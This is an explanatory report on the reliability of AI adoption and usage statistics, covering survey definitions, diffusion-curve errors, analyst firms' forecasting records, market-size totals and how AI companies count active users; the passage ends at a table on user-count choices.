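# How far forecasters can trust AI adoption and usage statistics

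## What AI adoption statistics measure and how forecasters use them

AI adoption statistics estimate how many people or organisations use artificial intelligence, and sometimes how much they use it. Forecasters use them as a starting point for projecting AI's effect on productivity, the revenue of AI companies or the demand for computing power. The figures come from government and academic surveys, AI companies, market-research firms and trackers of web traffic and payments. They often differ several-fold, only partly because of careless work. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compared three careful US surveys that put adoption in late 2025 at 18%, 41% and 78%.

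All three figures can be right because they measure different things. The 18% is the share of US firms using AI in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which counts every firm equally, whatever its size. The 41% is the share of workers who said they use generative AI for their job in the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), a quarterly academic survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. The 78% is the share of the labour force employed at firms whose executives reported some use of AI in the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, so a company with 10,000 staff adds all 10,000 even if only one department uses AI. Earlier estimates also varied widely. Allen cites a review of 16 surveys from around mid-2024 whose estimates of AI use at work ranged from about 5% to 40%.

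### The choices behind a figure

An AI adoption rate is the share of a given group that uses AI at all within a given period. Anyone calculating one has to choose the unit to count, the definition of AI, the time window and how much use counts as adoption.

The unit may be a firm, a worker or an account (and one person can hold several accounts). The definition of AI also affects the result. The 78% in the executives' survey falls to about 54% when the question is about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, instead of AI in general. The time window and the threshold for counting as a user matter just as much. The RPS question, which FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* reproduces, is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and sets no time period. In November 2025, 40.7% of workers said yes, but 35.2% of the same respondents had used it in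 the previous week and 12% had used it daily.

Estimates of daily use can also differ because their denominators differ. Allen also cites a December 2025 survey in which 33% of workers who use generative AI used it daily. The RPS's 12% is lower partly because its denominator includes non-users. Dividing it by the 40.7% who use generative AI gives 29%, so the two surveys nearly agree.

Intensity of use, as distinct from adoption, is how much adopters use AI, measured in hours, messages, money or tokens (the units of text, often parts of words, that AI models process and produce). In the second quarter of 2026, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, but it assisted only 6.3% of work hours. If users work about as long as everyone else, AI assisted roughly one in six of their work hours.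 The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) shows the same pattern by occupation. At least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half do in only 40%.

Whether a forecaster needs the adoption rate or the amount of use depends on the question. Allen points out that heavy token use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the current investment in AI infrastructure. Demand for computing power could therefore match a forecast even if the adoption rate barely changes, or miss it badly despite a sharp rise in adoption.

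### Starting level, growth rate and resolution source

A statistic can play three roles in a forecast, and each asks something different of it.

Forecasters use an adoption statistic in three ways. They use it as a starting level, the amount of AI use today, and for this it has to be about right in absolute terms. They also use it to estimate the growth rate, and for this it can be wrong in absolute terms, provided that it is wrong by the same proportion each time. Third, they use it as a resolution source, the statistic named in advance to decide whether a forecast was right. Accuracy matters less for this use, because a forecaster who knows that a series reads low should predict the low reading. But somebody must still be publishing the series when the forecast is due to be resolved, and its method must not have changed in a way nobody foresaw.

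### The logistic curve, level bias and drift

Diffusion, the spread of a technology through a population over time, tends to follow an S-shape: slow at first, then fast, then flattening as the remaining non-users run out. The usual formula for it is the logistic curve:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here y is the adoption rate at time t, measured in years. L is the ceiling that adoption approaches, t0 is the date when adoption reaches half of L, k sets how steeply adoption rises, and e is the constant, about 2.718. Adoption grows at a proportional rate of k(1 − y/L) a year, which is close to k at the start, half of k at the midpoint and nearly zero at the end.

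The logistic curve helps explain a second disagreement among the surveys. Firm adoption in the BTOS grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, from about 5.7% to 9.6%, while worker adoption in the RPS grew by 31% in the year to November. Percentage growth slows as adoption rises, and worker adoption was already much higher. With the ceiling L set at 100% for both, the growth rate k is about 0.56 for firms and 0.42 for workers, a smaller gap.

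Errors in the data affect the curve in two ways. A level bias shifts a whole series by a constant factor, as when a survey always misses half of all users. Drift is an error that changes over time. The table takes an invented case in which true adoption doubles from 5% to 10% in a year and the ceiling is 80%, and sets two faulty measurements beside it. (On a logistic curve the ratio y/(L − y) multiplies by e^k every year, so two readings are enough to find k once L is known.)

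| Measurement | Year 1 | Year 2 | k | Years from year 2 until adoption reaches 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 5% | 10% | 0.76 | 2.6 |
| Level bias: misses half of users in both years | 2.5% | 5% | 0.73 | 3.7 |
| Drift: counts a fifth too many in year 2 only | 5% | 12% | 0.97 | 1.8 |

With the level bias, measured adoption still doubles, so the estimated growth rate k hardly changes. But the forecaster thinks adoption is one doubling further from the ceiling than it is, and expects it to reach the halfway mark more than a year later than it will. Drift distorts the estimate of k itself. The overcount in year 2 is modest, but the forecaster mistakes it for faster growth and projects that growth forward.

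In principle, forecasters can keep level bias out of their dates by estimating L from the same faulty series, because the estimate of L then shrinks by the same factor as the readings. In practice, early data contain almost no information about L. With the correct readings of 5% and 10%, a ceiling of 80% implies 18.75% in the third year and a ceiling of 40% implies 17.5%, and few surveys are precise enough to detect the difference. So forecasters take L from another source, perhaps the share of jobs that people do at a computer, and the level bias then distorts the dates.

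What an adoption statistic measures sometimes changes all at once. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". Measured adoption went from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). A growth rate calculated across the change would show a boom that never took place. Because the bureau announced the change, forecasters can rescale the earlier or later figures to make them comparable. Gradual changes are harder to correct for because nothing in the series marks them. For example, reported use rises if workers slowly learn to recognise the AI features in software they already had.

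### A forecast with two baselines

Forecasts of AI-assisted work hours can depend heavily on the starting level. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%.

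The report describes 18% as a roughly fourfold rise from 4.1% in November 2024. The institute's summary of its results, quoted on the page for Manifold's prediction market *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, describes it as nine times the institute's estimate of 2% for September 2024. Both baselines come from the same research team and survey, the RPS, and they differ because they come from different stages of revision, not because AI use doubled in two months.

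The RPS team asks workers on how many days they used generative AI and for how long. Because workers give the duration as a range, the team can compute only a lower and an upper bound for the hours assisted, and the published series takes the midpoint, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*. In September 2024, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) gave bounds of 0.5% and 3.5%, whose midpoint is 2%. By June 2025, a revised version gave 1.3% to 5.4%. Murphy and colleagues then took 4.1% as the midpoint of a newer range, 1.6% to 6.6%, which the abstract of the paper's October 2025 revision rounds loosely to between 1 and 7%.

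Some of the increase may be real, because the later estimate comes from a later round of the survey, but some of it is due to revision. Bick and colleagues first reported that, in August 2024, 24.2% of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week. The FRED Blog now gives 28.2% for the same quarter. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* attributes the changes in the 2024 results to a new order of survey questions.

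The experts, meanwhile, had the old number in front of them. Their question form gave 2.0% as the historical baseline and described it as the average of the range in the June 2025 version. The average of that range is about 3.4%, and the form printed the range as well. (Murphy and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy in a footnote.)

The growth rate that the forecast implies depends on the baseline. Assisted hours must grow by about 42% a year to get from 2% in September 2024 to 18% at the end of 2030, but by only about 27% a year from 4.1% in November 2024. It is also unclear what the experts would have answered had they seen the newer figure. They might have kept the ninefold increase, which would give 37%, or kept 18% as an absolute level. Their short-range answer suggests that the 2% may have influenced them. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 4%, which is double the baseline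 on the form but slightly below what the revised series shows for late 2024.

Later data make the experts' median forecast of 18% look less bold than "nine times" suggested. The share of assisted hours rose from 4.1% in the last quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. It would reach about 23% by the end of 2030 if it kept growing at the same percentage rate, or about 13% if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points a year. The experts' median lies between the two, and six quarters of data are too few to show which extrapolation is better.

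The LEAP question asks what share of work hours a later round of the St. Louis Fed study, or a similar study, will *estimate* as assisted. If the study reports a range, the institute will take the average. If nobody publishes an acceptable study, the panel will estimate the answer itself. That now looks less likely, because the St. Louis Fed began releasing the hours figure quarterly in June 2026, according to the release dates in its *Real-Time Population Survey* listing. But forecasters are still predicting the midpoint of workers' bracketed recollections, collected with whatever questionnaire the team uses in 2030. An expert with excellent evidence that the true share will be 30% could be right about that share and still score poorly because the survey estimate differs from it.

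### Where the errors come from

The difficulty in the LEAP case comes mostly from definition and method, the most common source of trouble. "Assisted" is vague. If two workers each ask a chatbot one question and spend the next hour acting on the answer, one might honestly report a minute of use and the other an hour.

The effect of sampling is harder to see. The RPS draws its respondents from a commercial pool of about 15 million people who take online surveys for money, which Bick and colleagues say is not a random sample of the population. In August 2024, people aged 18 to 24 made up 8.1% of respondents but 14.9% of the population. The team corrects for this by giving under-represented groups more weight. But weighting by age and occupation cannot correct for interest in new software, and people who take paid online surveys may well be more interested in it than others like them, which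 would push the figures up.

Automated activity can inflate counts of visits, accounts and tokens. Bots that visit sites or open accounts can be counted as people. When one user gives a task to an AI agent that calls a model hundreds of times, token counts rise without any new users. The amount of automation changes from year to year, so it is a likely cause of drift.

A company that publishes its own figures also chooses which measure to announce and when, and it has a strong incentive to announce good months and stay quiet in bad ones. This selective disclosure can bias the published record upward even if every number is accurate.

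Publishers can also shape a figure in their own interest by choosing whom to count. *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% of "digital workers" use AI at work. Its publisher, Glean, sells AI software to workplaces, and the category leaves out a good part of the labour force. Survey respondents have interests too. Allen suggests that soon after chatbots appeared, when companies were worried about security, staff and managers may have been reluctant to admit using them, whereas senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Nobody has measured how strong either effect is. If Allen is right about the direction, part of the recorded growth in adoption comes from a change in what people are willing to say.

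## How analyst firms' technology forecasts have turned out

Analyst firms such as Gartner, IDC and Forrester sell technology research and forecasts to companies that buy technology and to companies that make it. Journalists and salespeople take many of their AI percentages from these firms. The firms have published predictions with dates attached for decades, so they have a longer track record than most other sources of AI figures, but outsiders can see only part of it.

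### How the firms make and sell predictions

At a large firm, each analyst covers a market and writes the predictions for it. Renee Murphy, who covers security at Forrester, told Tech Monitor, a trade publication, that an analyst is "pretty much left alone" to work out what will happen over the next quarter or the next five years. Murphy also thought forecasts improve when more people contribute, even people who know little about the subject. Gartner pointed to peer review and documented criteria, but the criteria it described are for reviewing products and vendors, not for making predictions.

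Analyst firms sell their research by subscription. Shaun Le Geyt, chief information officer (CIO) of the charity Parkinson's UK, put the price of the reports, with access to an analyst, at about £10,000 to £12,000. Gartner reported more than 14,000 client enterprises. Technology vendors also buy research, exhibit at the firms' conferences and use the forecasts to justify their product strategies. A vendor has little use for a forecast that its market will shrink, so the firms have a commercial reason to predict growth. This doesn't show that they inflate their forecasts, and their known misses go in both directions.

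Few firms publish a full record of their predictions, because clients renew their subscriptions for current research and access to analysts, and hardly anyone pays to learn how a five-year-old prediction turned out. A poor score would also be useful to competitors. Many predictions are also worded in ways that make them hard to score. For Computerworld's *Then and now . . . do IT analysts ever get it right?*, written around the end of 1998, journalists reviewed briefing notes that Gartner and IDC had handed out in earlier years and found few predictions that they could call clear failures or total successes. For example, analysts had predicted that the networking technology token ring would continue to lose market share, but none had written that it was a dead end.

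### The scores that firms give themselves

In 1997 Gartner reviewed 400 "strategic planning assumptions" from 1992, the predictions it gives clients to plan around, and judged 71% of them correct. According to Computerworld, the rate ranged from 68% for business applications and application development to 73% for platforms and operating systems. That gap could easily be chance, since the margin of error is about four points either way even for all 400 together.

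Gartner took the 71% as a sign that it had struck the right balance between stating the obvious and making hard long-term predictions. A firm can indeed score too high by predicting only what everybody expects. But Gartner itself judged which of its assumptions had come true, and the score can depend heavily on how it treated near misses. In 1991, for example, it predicted that most leading CASE tools (programs that help people design software) would support object-oriented methods by 1994, but most did not until 1998. Whether that counts as a hit depends on whether the date had to be right.

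Nucleus Research, a smaller firm, claims a much better record. Its head, Ian Campbell, wrote in *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge* (2015) that it had made 120 predictions in 12 years and that 94.2% of them, or 113, were accurate. He said Gartner, IDC and Forrester had never shown a track record, and challenged them to publish their own rates. He did not list the 120 predictions in the post.

Forrester reviews its predictions every autumn and publishes some of the results. *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* (2025) describes four hits and two misses. One hit is solid, because the satellite internet service Starlink passed the predicted 6 million subscribers by early June. Forrester also listed as a hit its prediction that three out of four companies building ambitious systems of AI agents on their own would fail, but this is doubtful because nobody had counted those companies.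 As evidence, Forrester cited an MIT report that 95% of organisations investing in generative AI were getting no return, and added its own estimate that agents were "in the same ballpark".

Even a prediction that failed can be ambiguous. Forrester predicted that 30% more CIOs at large firms would take charge of their company's chief data officer. In 2024, 39% of chief data officers reported to the CIO, so a 30% increase would take the share to about 51%. The review describes the expected increase as "almost doubling", which fits only if Forrester meant 30 percentage points, which would take the share to 69%. The share fell, so the prediction was wrong on either reading, but a rise to 55% would have met the first threshold and missed the second.

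### The Hype Cycle

Gartner's best-known product is a yearly chart, the Hype Cycle, which places emerging technologies on a single curve. The curve climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rises gently to a plateau of productive use. Gartner presents it as a view of how a technology will evolve over time, so a technology's position on the curve is a loose forecast.

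In 2016 the venture capitalist Michael Mullany looked for a retrospective of Gartner's hype cycle charts, found nothing useful and wrote one covering 20 years. Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles* says the predictions held up "Not that well." Icon is Mullany's own firm, so this is not an independent assessment. The opening, reprinted in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), reviews the first chart, from 1995. Object-oriented programming became so common that people stopped noticing it. "Emergent computing" disappeared. Speech recognition seemed nearly mature but took decades longer.

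Mullany also concluded, according to the blog post *Worth Reading* (2020), that nobody noticed some major technologies even as they were becoming mainstream. Gerard, a critic of the method, points out that the smartphone first appeared on Gartner's chart in 2006, already on the upward slope, without having passed through a peak. Gerard also objects that no empirical studies support the curve and that technologies vanish between editions. The disappearances matter most for measuring the forecasts' accuracy, because a technology that Gartner drops from the chart can't later be counted as a miss.

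### What a hit rate leaves out

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy looked for evidence on how well people forecast ten or more years ahead. He learned little from past forecasting exercises because of problems such as vague wording, missing probabilities, the lack of any baseline for comparison and weak incentives to be accurate. All of these problems apply to analyst firms' hit rates.

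The Brier score is a standard way to take confidence into account. It is the average of (p − o)² over all predictions, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Suppose two forecasters have the same hit rate, with 71 of 100 predictions coming true, as in Gartner's review. If one gave every prediction a 71% chance, the score is 0.21. If the other gave every prediction a 95% chance, the score is 0.26, which is worse than saying 50% every time.

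A hit rate also has to be calculated from a list of predictions fixed before anyone knows the outcomes. If Nucleus had made 80 more predictions that failed and were later forgotten, its true rate would be 113 out of 200, or 56.5%. There is no evidence that this happened, but a reader cannot rule it out without the list.

Forecasts can also be compared with a naive baseline, meaning one that somebody could make with no expertise, for example that last year's trend will continue. Forrester called its prediction that Starlink's subscriber numbers would double "a bold call", but they had also doubled the year before, so extending the trend would have given the same answer. That does not make the prediction bad, but it is no evidence that Forrester knew something others did not.

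Finally, hit rates count only the predictions a firm made, so a firm's score doesn't fall when it overlooks an important technology. Computerworld found no mention of the World Wide Web in the networking section of the agenda summary for Meta Group's 1993 conference, and no mention of the operating system Linux in IDC's printed briefing papers for 1996. Linux then rose from seventh to fourth place among operating systems in a single year. Such omissions may matter more than wrong dates to someone forecasting AI, where a product can go from no users to widespread use in months.

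### What outside researchers have found

Researchers who score other people's forecasts have less reason to be lenient than forecasters who score their own. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast, such as its method, subject and place of publication, affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they covered shorter time horizons.

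A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event fell between 1997 and 2003, while a two-year forecast had a margin of about seven months each way. By this standard, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

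Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts based on expert opinion had the highest share of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when. This makes sense because specialists know which technologies can work, but timing also depends on budgets, prices and rivals. An analyst's prediction that companies will adopt AI agents may therefore deserve more trust than the predicted year.

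Carie Mullins, who co-wrote the paper, extended the work in 2012 for the US Defense Department. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the larger sample of 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, of which the team could check 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a theoretical random guess. Muehlhauser is unconvinced by this comparison, and it doesn't show whether the methods beat a simple extrapolation, which would be more useful to know.

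Open Philanthropy then commissioned a study of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) applied the same 30% rule to 435 of them from 16 documents. Forecasts based on quantitative trend analysis succeeded 48% of the time, those from computer and mathematical models 38%, and those from expert opinion 16%. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, and the quantitative ones came from three documents with success rates from 20% to 68%, so the differences between methods may reflect differences between documents.

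This time, accuracy did not fall as forecasts looked further ahead. Forecasts 10 years ahead succeeded 34% of the time, and those more than 20 years ahead succeeded 36% of the time. The scoring rule may be part of the reason, since a 30-year forecast can miss by nine years in either direction and still count as a success, while a 10-year forecast can miss by only three. Success rates varied by subject, from 18% for the economy to 37% for technology and 41% for population, so forecasts of AI's effect on GDP may be less reliable than forecasts of what AI can do.

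Kott and Perconti (2018) reported a more optimistic result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. The two US Army researchers collected 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from 1990s writings, including a novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged the statements' accuracy, giving partial credit for those that were partly true. The average accuracy was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and computing averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

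One group found 76% accuracy at 20 years or more and another found 14% beyond ten, mostly because they asked different questions. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as having arrived if a working system had passed its tests, if somebody was selling it, or if any military was using it, even experimentally. A technology that arrived ten years early still counted. They deliberately did not ask how widely people had adopted it, because adoption also depends on markets and competition. They also left out statements too vague to judge and removed the caveats in the original forecasts.

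The table compares these results with the firms' own scores and with an older study, Albright (2002), *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* In that study, a panel judged 100 innovations that, in 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely.

| Forecasts | Who scored them | What counted as right | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gartner, 400 from 1992 | Gartner | Gartner's own judgement | 71% |
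| Nucleus, 120 over 12 years | Nucleus | Nucleus's own judgement | 94.2% |
| Technology forecasts, Fye and colleagues | Outside researchers | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Long-range forecasts, Mullins | Outside researchers | Event within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Military technology for 2020, Kott and Perconti | Ten Army scientists | A working system exists by 2020 | 76% |
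| Innovations for 1967–2000, Albright | Panel of technologists and futurists | Good and timely | Under 50% |

The rates range from 14% to 94%, and who scored the forecasts and what they counted as right probably explain more of that range than skill. Scores for individual futurists vary in the same way. Hinesight, a futurist's blog, reports self-assessed rates of about 67% for its author's group and 78% for Ray Kurzweil. Luu, an outsider applying strict rules, gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%.

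The outside studies largely agree that forecasts about computing do better than others. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right. Albright attributed this to steady trends towards more capability at lower cost, which were already visible in 1967 and which forecasters could extend. The same reasoning would apply to AI, but mainly to quantities with a long, steady history, such as the price of computing, and less to the share of firms using generative AI, which has only a short history.

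There is little evidence on how accurate forecasts of adoption dates are. Kott and Perconti mention TechCast, a forecasting project that predicts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. In its own validation studies, the typical error was one to three years for forecasts ten years ahead. That would be impressive, but the project apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30%.

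### Windows Phone and other misses

In 2011 IDC predicted that Windows Phone, Microsoft's smartphone operating system, would overtake the iPhone in 2015. According to Campbell, IDC moved the date to 2016 the next year. Tech Monitor reports that Windows Phone had less than 1% of the smartphone market in the last quarter of 2016. IDC's error was much bigger than a year or two in timing, since Windows Phone could have led the iPhone at that share only if Apple's share had also fallen below 1%.

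The prediction was less foolish than it looks now. Nokia, then the largest maker of mobile phones, announced in February 2011 that it would switch its smartphones from its own Symbian system to Windows Phone. Forecasters who assumed that Nokia's customers would stay could project a large market share for Microsoft, but those customers bought other companies' phones.

Gartner had gone wrong in the opposite way. In 2009 it predicted that Symbian would be the top system in 2012, with the iPhone fourth, and later fifth behind BlackBerry. Symbian was the market leader in 2009, so Gartner was expecting the leader to stay in front, and by 2012 both Symbian and BlackBerry had sunk to the bottom. IDC bet on a great change that never came, and Gartner on a stability that did not last. (Campbell, who tells both stories, runs a competing firm and chose them to embarrass its rivals.)

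The published numbers are enough to compare a few other missed forecasts with the simplest baseline, a forecast of no change. The numbers for the first two come from Computerworld, and those for the third come from Tech Monitor.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Firm's error | Error of a no-change forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDC: shipments of Novell NetWare servers, 1997 | +25% | −9.4% | 38% too high | 10% too high |
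| IDC: IT spending in Asia-Pacific, 1997/98 | +16% | −26% | 57% too high | 35% too high |
| Forrester: advertising spending, 2018 (UK result) | Flat | +6.3% | 6% too low | 6% too low |

In the NetWare row, IDC expected shipments to rise 25% from their 1996 level, but they fell 9.4%, so the forecast was 38% above the outcome. IDC had seen that Microsoft's rival product, Windows NT, was gaining ground, but it predicted a rise because it underestimated how fast. The error in the second row was due to the Asian financial crisis, which hardly anyone predicted. The crisis also contributed to the error in IDC's forecast that world semiconductor sales would reach $300 billion by 1998, when they came to about $125 billion.

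Journalists picked these cases because the forecasts were wrong, so the cases don't show that a no-change forecast generally beats the analysts. They do suggest that analysts err in both directions. IDC underestimated Windows NT, and Forrester expected advertising to stall. In early 2009 Gartner projected the sharpest fall in PC shipments in history, but later that year it reported the strongest growth in seven years. Both Mullins and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were about as likely to put an event too early as too late. Cutting every analyst forecast by a standard amount would therefore correct some of them and make others worse.

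### AI predictions that have fallen due

In July 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that by the end of 2025, "at least 30%" of generative AI projects would be abandoned after proof of concept (a small trial to see whether an idea works). This is Gartner's most quoted prediction about failed AI projects and one of the easier ones to check.

The best outside evidence comes from S&P Global, a financial-data company whose research arm, 451 Research, is itself an analyst firm. In its 2025 survey, organisations reported scrapping an average of 46% of their AI projects between proof of concept and broad adoption. The share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives rose from 17% to 42% in a year. The survey had more than 1,000 respondents in North America and Europe (CIO Dive, 2025). Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* later reported that at least 50% of projects were abandoned, but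 did not explain how Gartner measured this.

Gartner's prediction that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects was probably right. However, the S&P figure covers AI projects in general, and it averages over organisations, so a bank with 200 trials counts as much as a firm with two. The share of all projects abandoned, which is what Gartner predicted, could be higher or lower. The prediction was also an easy target, because any result from 30% to 100% would have satisfied it. Companies run trials so that they can drop ideas that do not work, and Gartner gave no figure for how often they abandon trials of ordinary software. Without that comparison, the prediction does not show that generative AI was doing unusually badly.

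Older predictions have also reached their target dates. Gartner (2018) published ten predictions for 2019 and beyond, three of them about AI. The table scores those three, the 2024 prediction and two from Forrester's 2025 list.

| Prediction | Deadline | Best evidence | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gartner, 2024: at least 30% of generative AI projects "abandoned after proof of concept" | End of 2025 | 46% of AI projects scrapped at the average organisation (S&P Global) | Probably right, but an easy target |
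| Gartner, 2018: 80% fewer missing people in mature markets than in 2018, thanks to AI face recognition | 2023 | No rich country has reported anything like such a fall | Wrong |
| Gartner, 2018: 20 million fewer US emergency department visits because of AI-enhanced virtual care | 2023 | No comparison year given, and nobody counts visits that virtual care prevented | Too vague to score |
| Gartner, 2018: "80 percent of AI projects will remain alchemy" | 2020 | No test for what counts as alchemy | Too vague to score |
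| Forrester: three in four companies that build "aspirational agentic architectures" on their own will fail | End of 2025 | A report on returns from generative AI in general | Unproven; Forrester counts it as a hit |
| Forrester: the largest cloud companies will miss their carbon goals, but improve | End of 2025 | Goals missed, with no improvement | Half right; Forrester counts it as a miss |

Six predictions are too few for a reliable hit rate, and the result would also depend on how unclear outcomes were counted. The rate would be 50% if only the two clear verdicts counted, and 17% if everything short of a clear success counted as a failure. A small difference in wording can make a prediction untestable. Gartner's predictions about missing people and emergency visits both include a number and a year, but only the first has a stated baseline, 2018. The second could mean a fall in total visits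 or a fall compared with what would have happened otherwise, which no statistic records.

Predictions that a given percentage of enterprises will "use" AI have a similar weakness. In the same 2025 survey, S&P Global found that 45.6% of organisations had AI in production and about 41% more were at the proof-of-concept stage. A prediction that 80% of enterprises would use AI by 2025 would be badly wrong if only production counts, but right if trials count too. The share of US firms using AI in the Census Bureau's survey is far lower than either figure. The original prediction may not name a resolution source, so the forecaster has to choose one.

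The S&P survey also asked organisations to predict their own use, and in 2024 they forecast too little growth, even though they knew their own plans and were looking only a year ahead. Among organisations already investing in AI, the share using generative AI throughout the organisation rose from 13% to 27% in a year, and the share using it in some departments or projects rose from 28% to 33%. Organisations then expected company-wide use to reach 40% by the end of 2025.

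### Why "AI market size" totals differ

Analyst firms also publish totals for the size of the AI market, which depend heavily on what each firm includes. In a hypothetical case, a company pays $100 for an AI writing tool. The toolmaker pays $40 to the developer of the underlying model, the developer pays $25 to a cloud provider, and the cloud provider spends $15 on chips. The customer has spent $100 on AI, but an analyst who counts only models will report $40, and one who adds up the AI revenue of all four suppliers will report $180.

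Analysts must also decide how to count older software that gains AI features. Suppose a vendor adds an AI assistant to a $30 office package and raises the price to $33. The AI market grows by $3 if the analyst counts only the price increase, and by $33 if the analyst counts the whole package. As more vendors add assistants, totals that include whole packages rise even if customers barely spend more. This is drift, the kind of error that distorts growth rates, and it comes from the definition even when the counting is correct.

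Apparently similar figures for future AI revenue can be far apart. S&P Global (2025) forecast that revenue in the generative AI software market would grow 39.3% a year from 2024, to $103 billion in 2029. S&P noted that this seemed out of line with studies suggesting that AI would need trillions of dollars in annual revenue by 2030 to pay for its computing power.

The first figure is a prediction of what customers will spend on one category of software, while the second is the revenue needed for the expected computing power to pay for itself. That money could come from outside the software market, for instance from advertising or from savings inside a company that builds its own AI. It may also never arrive. A forecaster who treats the larger figure as a prediction therefore assumes that the investment will succeed.

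Market totals are still useful if the forecaster works backwards from them. A forecast of $103 billion in 2029, after five years of growth at 39.3%, implies a market of about $20 billion in 2024 and about $38 billion in 2026. The forecaster can compare these nearer figures with the sales that AI companies report. If the companies' sales are already far higher, either the forecast is too low or its definition leaves out much of what they sell. Either way, the 2029 figure is a poor guide to total AI revenue. Growth rates are safer than totals, provided that the firm kept the same definition throughout.

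### Are the forecasts only planning aids?

Defenders of technology forecasting often reply that accuracy is the wrong test. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that accuracy is desirable but that a forecast can succeed without it. Vanston, chairman of the forecasting company Technology Futures, says that forecasts are valuable because they improve decisions, and that the best ones often don't come true because people act on the warning. Forrester's Murphy is more modest, telling Tech Monitor that no CIO should rely on analysts' predictions alone.

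A company that reads about failing AI projects may set a clearer goal for its own, and it benefits whether the true failure rate is 30% or 50%. Computerworld collected analyst firms' wrong predictions but still concluded that the firms were worth the money for their advice on major trends and turning points. It said clients should put less trust in predictions that were more detailed or looked further ahead.

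We can check Vanston's point about warnings against the Gartner prediction on abandoned projects. If clients had acted on it successfully, fewer projects than predicted should have failed, but on the S&P figures more did. Perhaps even more would have failed without the warning, but if we accept that reply, no result could count against the defence. The argument also doesn't explain most of the errors described above. For example, IDC's forecast that Windows Phone would rise didn't fail because people took it as a warning and prevented the rise.

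The better test is whether the forecasts lead clients to make different and better decisions, but no study above measures that. The CIOs whom Tech Monitor interviewed did not rate the predictions highly. Greg Morley of the construction company United Living said a prediction paper occasionally lent weight to a business case, but he valued advice from peers and trade reports far more. Another CIO, who had subscribed to Gartner for several years, liked the background on broad trends but found the predictions never specific enough to a particular business. These are only a few opinions, but they come from the people the planning defence is about.

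A planner can use the prediction that many AI trials will fail without relying on the 30% figure, but a forecaster who puts that figure into a model needs it to be about right. Even if the planning defence is correct, it is of little use to the forecaster, because making it means giving up the claim that the figure is about right.

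## User counts announced by AI companies

AI companies can count how much their products are used because their servers record every message, while analyst firms have to estimate it from the outside. For a single product, the company's own count is often the best figure available. But each company decides who counts as a user and when to publish, and no accounting standard governs either choice.

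### How a company counts active users

An active user is an account or device that did something in a product within a stated period. The company chooses which event makes somebody active, such as sending a message or just opening the app, and the window, usually a day, a week or a month. It then counts every account with at least one such event in that window. For people who haven't signed in, it counts devices or browsers instead. It removes duplicates, so that an account that sent 50 messages counts once, and decides which products to add together.

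OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts users as active only if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month, and it excludes under-18s. OpenAI wrote this definition for a study of individual plans, so its headline totals may follow slightly different rules.

Duplicates are hard to remove from user counts. OpenAI has acknowledged that it may double-count people who use ChatGPT on two devices without signing in, or who keep two accounts under different email addresses. Shared accounts make the count too low, since a family that shares one account counts as a single user.

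The table shows how much these choices can matter. The example is an invented chatbot inside a messaging app, and we assume that one user in 20 has two accounts.

| What the company counts | Total |
| --- | --- |
| People who sent a message this week | 10 million |
| Accounts that sent a message this week | 10.5 million |
| Accounts that sent a message this month (6 million more people use it less than weekly) | 16.8 million |
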